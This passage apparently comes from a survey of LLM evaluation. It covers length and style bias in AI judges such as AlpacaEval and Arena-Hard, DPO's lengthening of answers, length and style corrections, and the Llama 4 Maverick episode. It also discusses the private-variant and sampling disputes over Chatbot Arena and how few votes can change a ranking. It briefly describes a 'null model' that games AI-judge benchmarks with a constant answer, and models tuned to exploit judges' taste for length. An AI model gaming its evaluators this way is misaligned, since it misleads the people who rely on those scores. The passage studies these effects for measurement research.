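AlpacaEval's developers checked their judge against 20,000 human annotations. They also compared their leaderboard's ranking of models with Chatbot Arena's and found a Spearman correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Arena-Hard's developers reported 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings, at a cost of $20 per model, in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024).

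High correlations across dozens of models do not guarantee that a judge can measure a small improvement in one of them. If stronger models also tend to write longer answers, a judge that partly rewards length will still rank most models correctly.

### Longer answers

How strongly AI judges favor longer answers depends on the judge and on what makes the answer longer. In one test, the MT-Bench researchers took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded them with rephrased copies of the list items. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

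GPT-4 Turbo still rewards more detailed answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) added a sentence to AlpacaEval's prompts asking for as much detail as possible. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 15.7% to 24.4% without any change to the model, well above the scores of Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct (18.3%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.8%) on the standard prompts.

DPO can have a similar effect. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Rafailov, the first author of the original DPO paper, reports on 2.8-billion-parameter models trained with DPO on two sets of human preferences. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries of Reddit posts, but the DPO models' answers were about twice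 as long on average.

To find out why, Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward DPO gives an answer, which is β times the change in the answer's log-probability. This reward had little or no relation to length among answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation among the DPO models' own answers. DPO had turned a weak pattern in the data into a strong preference for length that appeared only in new, longer answers.

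They then added a length penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\bigr)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in answer y, and α (alpha) sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the model learn less from pairs in which length alone could explain the preference. If α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair starts with a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.69, so it has less influence on training. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the margin starts at −0.5 and the loss at 0.97, so the pair has more influence.

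With β unchanged, the penalty made answers much shorter, while win rates judged by GPT-4 changed too little to rule out chance. Much of the extra length had therefore brought no measurable benefit, even with a judge that favors long answers. When Park and colleagues compared models whose answers had the same average length, the penalty improved win rates by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. This comparison isolates the penalty's effect less well because the ordinary DPO models needed a higher β to keep their answers short.

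Length also affected when training seemed finished. On dialogue, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, by which time its answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Further training made the answers longer without raising the win rate. With the penalty, the win rate kept improving over two epochs and ended higher, with answers almost half as long.

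*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used a different correction and also reported better results, with answers 10% to 40% shorter. Park and colleagues suspected that many open models had the same problem, since nine of the top ten on the Open LLM Leaderboard used DPO at the time. But that leaderboard ranked models using fixed-answer tests, not AI judges.

### When longer training examples help

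Long answers are sometimes better, so a preference for them is not always a mistake. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca's 52,000 training examples, without checking their quality. They compared this model with one trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had carefully chosen or written by hand. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest answers in 46.3% of cases and the LIMA model in 28.3%, and called the rest ties.

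Zhao and colleagues argue that length bias does not explain this result. The two models' answers were about equally long. In another experiment, they prompted a model trained on all of Alpaca to write longer answers. Its answers then averaged 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the model trained on long examples, but the judges still preferred the model trained on long examples. Human raters told to ignore length also preferred it to the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 comparisons.

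Some of their other checks are weaker. They stopped rival models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, but a model forced to continue past its natural stopping point may well ramble. The human and equal-length comparisons are better evidence that training on longer examples improved the answers.

The study also makes it harder to credit DPO for a good AlpacaEval score. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to improve the style and detail of the 1,000 long answers, then trained Llama 2 7B on the improved answers, also using a technique called NEFTune. The model scored 7.88% on AlpacaEval 2. Tülu 2 7B, which was trained on 326,000 instruction examples and then with DPO on 64,000 preference pairs, scored 8.20%. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

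### NEFTune's 35-point gain

NEFTune had become known through a much larger AlpacaEval result. During supervised fine-tuning, it adds random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that adding this noise while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Alpaca raised the model's win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval from 29.79% to 64.69%. The paper said the technique seemed to be "a free lunch".

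With NEFTune, scores on four fixed-answer tests stayed about the same, and the answers became longer. When asked about quantum computing, the ordinary Alpaca model gave a brief definition, while the NEFTune model explained the main concepts and listed possible applications. Many users would prefer the second answer. Jain and colleagues argued that extra length alone could not explain the gains. They thought the noise kept the model from copying the training examples' wording and length too closely.

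But the 35-point headline gain was much larger than NEFTune's usual effect. Alpaca's training answers are short, so a model trained on them had a lot of room to improve by writing longer ones. On three other datasets, the gains were between 7.5 and 9.3 points. Zhao and colleagues later found a gain of 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 2 7B, but at most 0.3 points with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B.

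### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues tried to estimate what AlpacaEval's win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the opponent's. They fitted this formula to the judge's past verdicts:

$$q = \sigma\Bigl(\theta_m - \theta_b \;+\; \phi_m \tanh\frac{L_m - L_b}{s} \;+\; (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Bigr)$$

Here q is the predicted probability that the judge prefers model m to the opponent b on prompt x. The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the overall difference between the models, including any difference in style. The second term is the effect of length. L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of the difference, and φ_m measures how strongly the verdicts on model m depend on length. The tanh function levels off, so each extra sentence matters less as the difference in length grows. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty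 of the prompt and ψ_m − ψ_b is how differently the two models respond to difficulty. This term separates the effect of difficulty from the effect of length.

To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero, keep the other two, and average over all prompts:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = 100 \times \text{average of } \sigma\bigl(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\bigr)$$

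Suppose that on some prompt the first and third terms add up to −0.4, and the length term adds 0.6. The predicted probability of a win is then σ(0.2), or 55%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

The table gives win rates for three ways of prompting the same models, before and after the correction.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | before correction | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
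| GPT-4 Turbo | after correction | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct | before correction | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct | after correction | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | before correction | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | after correction | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | before correction | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | after correction | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

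The correction works very well for Mixtral. For the last two models, the corrected score still varies by about 12 points, not much less than before. Some of that variation may be legitimate, because an answer can be too concise to be useful.

The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an increase just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The correction generally moved commercial models up the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, and the largest falls were among open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

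They did not try to correct for anything except length. A judge's taste for lists or for answers like its own stays in the first term, and so does any failure to notice errors. The correction also removes the benefit of length when the extra text is useful. And it has trouble with a model that is equally verbose on every prompt, because the formula then has no shorter answers to compare and will tend to count the effect of length as quality. (Chatbot Arena later made a similar adjustment for style in its human votes.)

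### Snorkel's rise and fall on AlpacaEval

Snorkel AI, a data company, had already seen how length could affect a DPO model's rank. In January 2024 its fine-tune of Mistral reached second place on AlpacaEval, behind GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge and the baseline that every model was compared with. The company describes the project in *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024).

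The team took prompts from UltraFeedback and had the model write several answers to each. They used PairRM, a small ranking model, to pick the best and worst answers, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The improved model wrote new answers for another round. The team found DPO easier and cheaper than RLHF, which had been unstable in earlier attempts and sometimes made the model very repetitive. The company concluded that DPO in a loop with a reward model could align high-performing models at scale.

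PairRM and AlpacaEval's judge both preferred longer answers. Snorkel's model learned to write them, and its answers were more than twice as long as those of the June 2023 GPT-4. Snorkel AI noticed the problem and asked AlpacaEval to adjust for length. The correction lowered the model's score from 34.9% to 30.0% and moved it down eight places. By April it was 12th, partly because newer models had overtaken it.

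A score of 30.0% was still very good for a small model, and it put Snorkel's entry almost level with the June 2023 GPT-4. However, the entry's name ends in "best-of-16", which normally means the system writes 16 answers to each prompt and a ranking model picks one. The score therefore reflects both DPO and this selection.

### Judges and the models they taught

A judge may also favor models trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the fine-tuned copies on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

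The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 62% win rate and Gemini gives that student 38%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 12 points, or 24%, above it. The leakage score is the average of this percentage and the equivalent one for Gemini's student.

With students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama write so similarly that neither could favor its own student. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their characteristic style, the bias between GPT and Gemini fell by about half. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers when asked to, so they seem to respond to familiar features without identifying the source.

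This bias matters for Zephyr because GPT-4 both labeled its preference data and graded its answers. But Li and colleagues found much less leakage with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning, 5.2% against 23.6%, in an experiment where the large models only chose the better of two existing answers. The bias should therefore help models that imitate the judge's writing more than models that learn from its preferences. It probably doesn't explain Zephyr's advantage over the version that imitated UltraFeedback's best answers, although most of those answers came from models other than GPT-4.

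The effect on real rankings may be modest. Three Vicuna models, trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues also had three models judge the same five systems, and the order was the same each time. But those five were far apart, and a small bias could still reverse a close comparison.

### Style and correctness

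Feuer and colleagues tested how much weight AI judges give to different qualities. They modified Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge rated completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness and also gave an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

The style figure may partly be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. The safety figure is also hard to interpret, because most models had nearly the same safety score. A second experiment avoids these problems. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their top-scoring model, a Llama 3 8B fine-tune trained with DPO, and changed one aspect of them at a time. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's Arena-Hard score by 13%. Compressing the answers as much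 as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

A training method that makes a model more polite and less accurate could gain on this test, although people would also dislike sarcastic answers and could miss a single wrong fact. In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter fine-tune outranked GPT-4, and Feuer and colleagues attributed this to the fine-tune's verbose, didactic and bland politeness.

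They also compared eight leading models across several benchmarks. Arena-Hard's correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.81, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. With eight models, these estimates are so imprecise that a measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. They then combined 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, with about 152,000 questions. They concluded that judges' preferences do not correlate with results on these tests, and that the amount and variety of SFT data had the largest effect on those results.

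*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a top score from an AI judge does not guarantee useful answers. It tested a "null model" that gives the same answer to every prompt. The model got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had scored 8.99. The null model was a deliberate attack, and its scores are not evidence that Zephyr or any other public model cheated.

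### Random variation and changes of judge

Grades also vary when nobody is trying to influence them. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reported that the same model often got different MT-Bench scores on a single question. In its example, GPT-4 gave a coding answer 5 points once and 4 points another time.

Much of this variation averages out. If repeated grades for each answer differ with a standard deviation of one point, the average of 160 grades has a standard deviation of about 0.08. But the differences between training methods on MT-Bench are also small. When Wang and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model further DPO training, its score rose from 8.1 to 8.2. The same training looked much more effective on AlpacaEval 2, where the model's length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 41.2%.

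A new version of the judge can cause larger changes. For DPO applied to a Mistral chat model, Wang and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 20.5%, while the paper on SimPO, an alternative to DPO, had reported 26.8%. They attributed the gap to the version of GPT used as the judge. Many claimed improvements over DPO are smaller than 6 points, so comparing a new method with a score copied from an older paper can be misleading.

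### What AI judges are good for

Results are quite repeatable with the same version of the judge. When Wang and colleagues evaluated one model on AlpacaEval 2 three times, the standard deviation was about 0.15 points. The choice of prompts adds more uncertainty, up to about 1.8 points with 805 prompts. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that AlpacaEval also stores past verdicts so that developers don't have to pay for them again.

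AI judges are cheap enough that developers can test many versions of a model during development, which would be slow and expensive with human raters. A judge is most useful for comparing two versions trained from the same starting point, such as one with DPO and one with more SFT, because both have the same underlying knowledge and many of the judge's biases affect them equally. Biases about length and style are exceptions, because preference training changes both directly. A careful comparison therefore includes answer lengths alongside a length-controlled win rate, a repeat of the test with an unrelated judge, and a separate check of factual accuracy.

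AI judges remain in wide use. *FairJudge* (2026) calls them a practical paradigm for evaluation but notes that their robustness is still an open problem. In November 2026, Snorkel AI reported that an AI judge preferred a Qwen model's work to human experts' in 36.4% of comparisons before Snorkel trained the model on 1,105 professional tasks, and in 44.0% afterward.

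## Rankings from human votes

AI judges substitute for people, and their developers usually check them against Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. By November 22, 2026, the text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026). Visitors write their own prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak, and a model can't succeed by pleasing one judge. The ranking's own weaknesses come from how the site turns votes into scores and how developers choose which models to enter.

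### How votes become scores

The simplest ranking would go by each model's share of wins, but then a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. The site instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which is also the assumption about preferences behind DPO. Every model gets a score R, and the chance that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

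A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the details. A tie counts as half a win for each model. Since only differences between scores matter, the site fixed one model, Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114 points and scored the others relative to it.

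A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A should beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. A new model can therefore get a rank without being compared with every other model.

Small leads mean very little. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives the ranking for the week ending September 6, 2026. The top ten text models lay between 1507 and 1492, a gap of 15 points. The formula gives

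$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-15/400}} \approx 0.52$$

so voters would prefer the first model to the tenth about 52 times out of 100. It would take more than 2,000 direct votes between two models to tell such a small edge from an even split. By late November the top ten had spread out to 26 points, which is a 54% chance.

The scores also have margins of error. In the September list, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points, give or take 5, from about 27,000 votes. A newer version, Claude Fable 5.1, was third with 1504, give or take 11, from about 2,900 votes. Its true rank could easily have been anywhere from first to ninth.

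Voters see larger differences between models on some tasks. In the site's web development ranking that week, the top ten models spanned 172 points, so the first would beat the tenth 73% of the time. This may be because a broken web page is easier to notice than a slightly worse answer to an everyday question.

### Style control

In 2024, users wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) looked for the answer in how the models wrote. LMSYS, which then ran the site, added four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

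$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\bigl(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\bigr)$$

Here β is a model's strength after the correction. The z terms compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and each γ (gamma) measures how strongly voters respond to that feature. The length term starts from the difference in length divided by the two answers' combined length. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval uses the same idea, but here the votes come from people.

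Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS rescaled the features to make them comparable. If it divided them by their standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than one from an equally strong model would win 56% of the time. That advantage would equal about 43 points, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

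Before the correction, five models were tied for sixth place, because the site gives models the same rank when the votes don't show a clear difference between them. The table shows the corrected ranks of those five models and Claude 3 Opus.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
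| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models fell and the Claude models rose, which fits what users had suspected. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first under every correction. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first.

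Length is hard to separate from formatting because long answers also tend to have more lists and headers. When LMSYS corrected for formatting alone, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because it absorbed part of the effect of length. LMSYS also warned that the analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and often better, and the correction can't separate that kind of length from padding. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone because newer models on the site seemed more expressive than their predecessors.

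DPO can make a model's answers about twice as long. As with AI judges, this could move the model up many places in a ranking based on human votes, even if it doesn't know more or reason better.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and promoted the second place of one of the models, Maverick, on the site, by then called LMArena. Testers soon noticed that the Maverick they could download seemed worse than its rank suggested. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" instead, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

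LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The model's answers were consistently longer than its rivals' and had more formatting and many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also promised to update its policies. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The same report says that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules.

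LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on April 12. The Decoder cautioned that score differences were often marginal, and that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above some widely used Claude models. A fall of 30 places is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, but few people would have noticed the model at its lower rank, whereas it had earlier seemed to rival the best in the world.

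Style control left most of the experimental version's advantage in place, lowering it only from second place to fifth. If length and formatting had explained the whole advantage, the correction should have brought it much closer to the released version. Voters probably also liked its tone, or the emoticons, which the correction did not yet cover. Meta may also have improved the experimental version in ways unrelated to style.

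Maverick is one of the clearest public examples of how far post-training can move a model in a ranking of human votes. The two versions shared a name and presumably a base model, but Meta did not say what it had done differently, so nobody could tell which method had pleased the voters.

### Private tests and unequal data

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Maverick was part of a larger pattern. They combined several sources, covering 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper discloses that most of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company that had entered its own models and suspected that the site showed them to visitors too rarely.

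To find models that developers were testing in secret, the team collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company, though such answers are sometimes wrong. By this count, Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main ranking before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the ranking for image understanding. Google had tested ten on the main ranking, and the team found none from university labs. The data came from the months just before the Llama 4 release, so other companies may have tested as many variants as Meta at other times.

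The site did not require developers to publish the scores of private variants, so a company could test many and release the best one without disclosing the others.

Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how often the site showed each company's models. The highest daily share they recorded for a single model from Google or OpenAI was 34% of all comparisons, while the highest for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Over the whole period, OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many developers together received 29.7%. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, each comparison sends the developer a real user's prompt, so companies whose models appear more often collect more material to train on.

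Such prompts are useful because many of them recur. The team had received about 197,000 single-turn prompts through Cohere's own entries, and on average about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. 新智元's *年入1亿美元！两个90后伯克利室友，搞出最赚钱的AI生意* (2026), a supportive Chinese article about the company, presents almost the same fact more favorably. It says that about 80% of each day's prompts are new, so no model can memorize the answers in advance.

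To see how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
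| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU's general knowledge questions fell slightly. The team did not tune any settings, so a company that did could probably gain more. The comparison of training data is well controlled, and the gain is larger than most papers report for a new preference method. A developer who adopted DPO and also had a good supply of Arena prompts could easily credit DPO for gains that came from the prompts.

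Retiring models can also distort the rankings. The team found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model's score is based on the prompts people sent while it was active, and the mix of prompts has since changed. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a small simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, altered the order of the four. The simulation used invented win rates, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on the real site.

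### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Their measured scores will still differ, because each depends on a limited number of votes. The errors roughly follow a normal distribution, and the standard error is the typical size of one. The chance that a single variant's error is below z standard errors is Φ(z), the normal distribution function. The best of the 27 is below z only if all of them are, so

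$$P(\text{best} \le z) = \Phi(z)^{27}$$

This equals one half when Φ(z) is 0.975, at z = 1.95. So half the time, the top variant will score more than 1.95 standard errors above its true score. The average excess is slightly higher, at 2.0 standard errors, because the best score is occasionally far too high but almost never far too low.

The site's margin of error is 10 or 11 points for a model with about 3,000 votes. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is a little over 5 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants will score about 10 or 11 points too high. An error that large would have lifted the seventh model in the September 2026 list into a tie for third.

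Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The first gap is about 1.1 standard errors and can easily be luck. The second is about 2.2, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

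### The operators' reply

The site's operators answered point by point in a reply that Arena still hosts. They did not deny the private tests. They confirmed in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report on the study, that they had helped Meta test Llama 4 before its release, as they had many other developers.

Arena's best argument concerns the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in one place that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These claims can't both be true under the same assumptions, because testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum. Arena pointed out that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. To gain 100 points from ten variants, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, more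 than ten times the error from 3,000 votes. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This agrees well with the calculation above, since the best of 50 equal variants scores about 2.25 standard errors too high.

Arena added that the bias disappears as new votes come in. This is right, because votes cast after a company has picked its winner did not influence the choice. But the bias fades slowly if the site pools old and new votes. A variant that starts 10 points too high after 3,000 votes will still be 6 points too high after 2,000 more, and about 1 point too high once it has 27,000 in total. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. That is an improvement, but 2,000 new votes remove less than half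 of the bias in this example. Companies also announce their rank on the day of the release, and few people check it again a month later.

If the variants really differ, most of the gain from choosing the best one reflects that difference rather than statistical error. Arena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable for a company choosing a product, but Maverick shows that the public may not get the variant voters like best. Selecting among variants also makes the score hard to use as evidence about a method. The best of 27 attempts shows what a company can achieve with a lot of selection, and a rival with a better method but only one attempt may well rank lower.

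Arena replied that the identical copies' two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, and the test matters because a developer allowed to keep the higher of two scores benefits from such noise.

The dispute over open models was mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The lower figure leaves out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose parameters are public but whose training data are not. The paper's figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. On sampling, Arena said it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often make several of them.

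Arena also denied that its policy was unstated. It said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system could handle. It had helped Cohere itself with nine unreleased models in early 2025. But Arena announced that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one was unclear on this and that small labs may not have known they had the option.

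Finally, Arena objected that the training experiment used Arena-Hard's AI judge instead of human votes. This is a fair criticism of the claim about Arena scores, since human voters might have been less impressed. The experiment still shows that a modest amount of Arena data can teach a model to do much better on Arena's kind of prompt without improving its general knowledge.

### How few votes can change first place

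Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones, and refitted the scores to confirm the result.

Deleting two of the 57,477 votes in an older Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both deleted votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a much weaker model, once to Vicuna 13B, ranked 43rd, and once to a model ranked 45th.

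Such upsets have a large influence because each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95. One careless vote for a weak opponent can therefore cancel out 19 expected wins.

| Ranking | Judged by | Votes deleted to change first place | Share of all votes |
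|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Web development | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts judged answers to carefully written questions. Its six models were also far apart in quality, which would make any ranking hard to overturn. Their own results show that a ranking's sensitivity depends on the gap between scores.

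The finding is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Deleting two at random would almost never make a difference. If deleting two votes can reverse the order of two models, they were practically tied, and their order shouldn't have mattered to readers. The same method reversed the top two teams in a dataset of 109,892 basketball games by deleting 17 of them. But people do care which model comes first, and companies advertise it. Other studies have shown that a few hundred planted votes can change the top models' rankings.

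### A referee paid by the players

The site became a company in the spring of 2025 and raised $100 million within weeks, at a valuation of $600 million, according to 新智元. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how their models do with the site's users. In January 2026 investors valued the company at $1.7 billion. By June its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. The figure is extrapolated from current sales, and the chief executive acknowledged that customers pay by use rather than by subscription.

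Arena earns its money from some of the companies it ranks. It evaluates publicly released models for free, and customers pay for additional analysis. It describes its mission as truthful and scientific evaluation, and says that its testing policy treats all developers alike. It has also released much of its data and code, which allowed outsiders to check its rankings.

Before the paid service existed, Singh and colleagues argued that policies favoring a few large companies had damaged the ranking's scientific integrity. They objected that volunteers' votes mostly benefited commercial developers. They asked the site to publish every variant's score, limit each developer to perhaps three private tests at a time, and retire open and proprietary models at equal rates. They also acknowledged how much work a small group had put into the site, and thought many of the problems came from gradual concessions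 rather than a plan.

A developer can benefit without buying votes, because the paid analysis shows what the site's users like and dislike about a model, and the developer can train the next version accordingly. Voters would really prefer the new model, but its higher score would come partly from better feedback that the developer paid for, and someone comparing training methods can't separate that effect from the effect of the method.

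### Votes as evidence about training methods

A model's rank on Arena reflects its base model, training data, post-training and settings together. Settings alone can move a model several places. In the September 2026 list, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1498 points, and the same model with a setting labeled "high" had 1505.

Community fine-tunes, which did much to spread DPO, are rare near the top of these rankings. The only one among the 20 models in LMSYS's August 2024 table was Athene-70B, which the startup Nexusflow fine-tuned from Llama 3. In September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google made all of the top ten models. Large companies seldom publish enough about their training for outsiders to connect a model's rank with a method, and even when they do, the models differ in many other ways.

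Votes could still give very good evidence if someone entered two versions of one model that differed only in the preference method. With 3,000 votes each, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A method whose answers won 55% of the time would lead by 35 points, which the test would easily detect. Cohere's test of its two Aya Vision 32B versions had nearly this design. Meta's 27 variants may well have included such comparisons, but the scores are not public.

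## Controlled comparisons of DPO with other methods

Since 2024, several groups have trained the same model with DPO and with another method and compared the results. They mostly used small models, with at most 34 billion parameters, and often relied on AI judges.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a controlled comparison, DPO and the other method should start from the same SFT model, and therefore the same base model, and train on the same preference data. The same version of the same judge should then grade both sets of answers.

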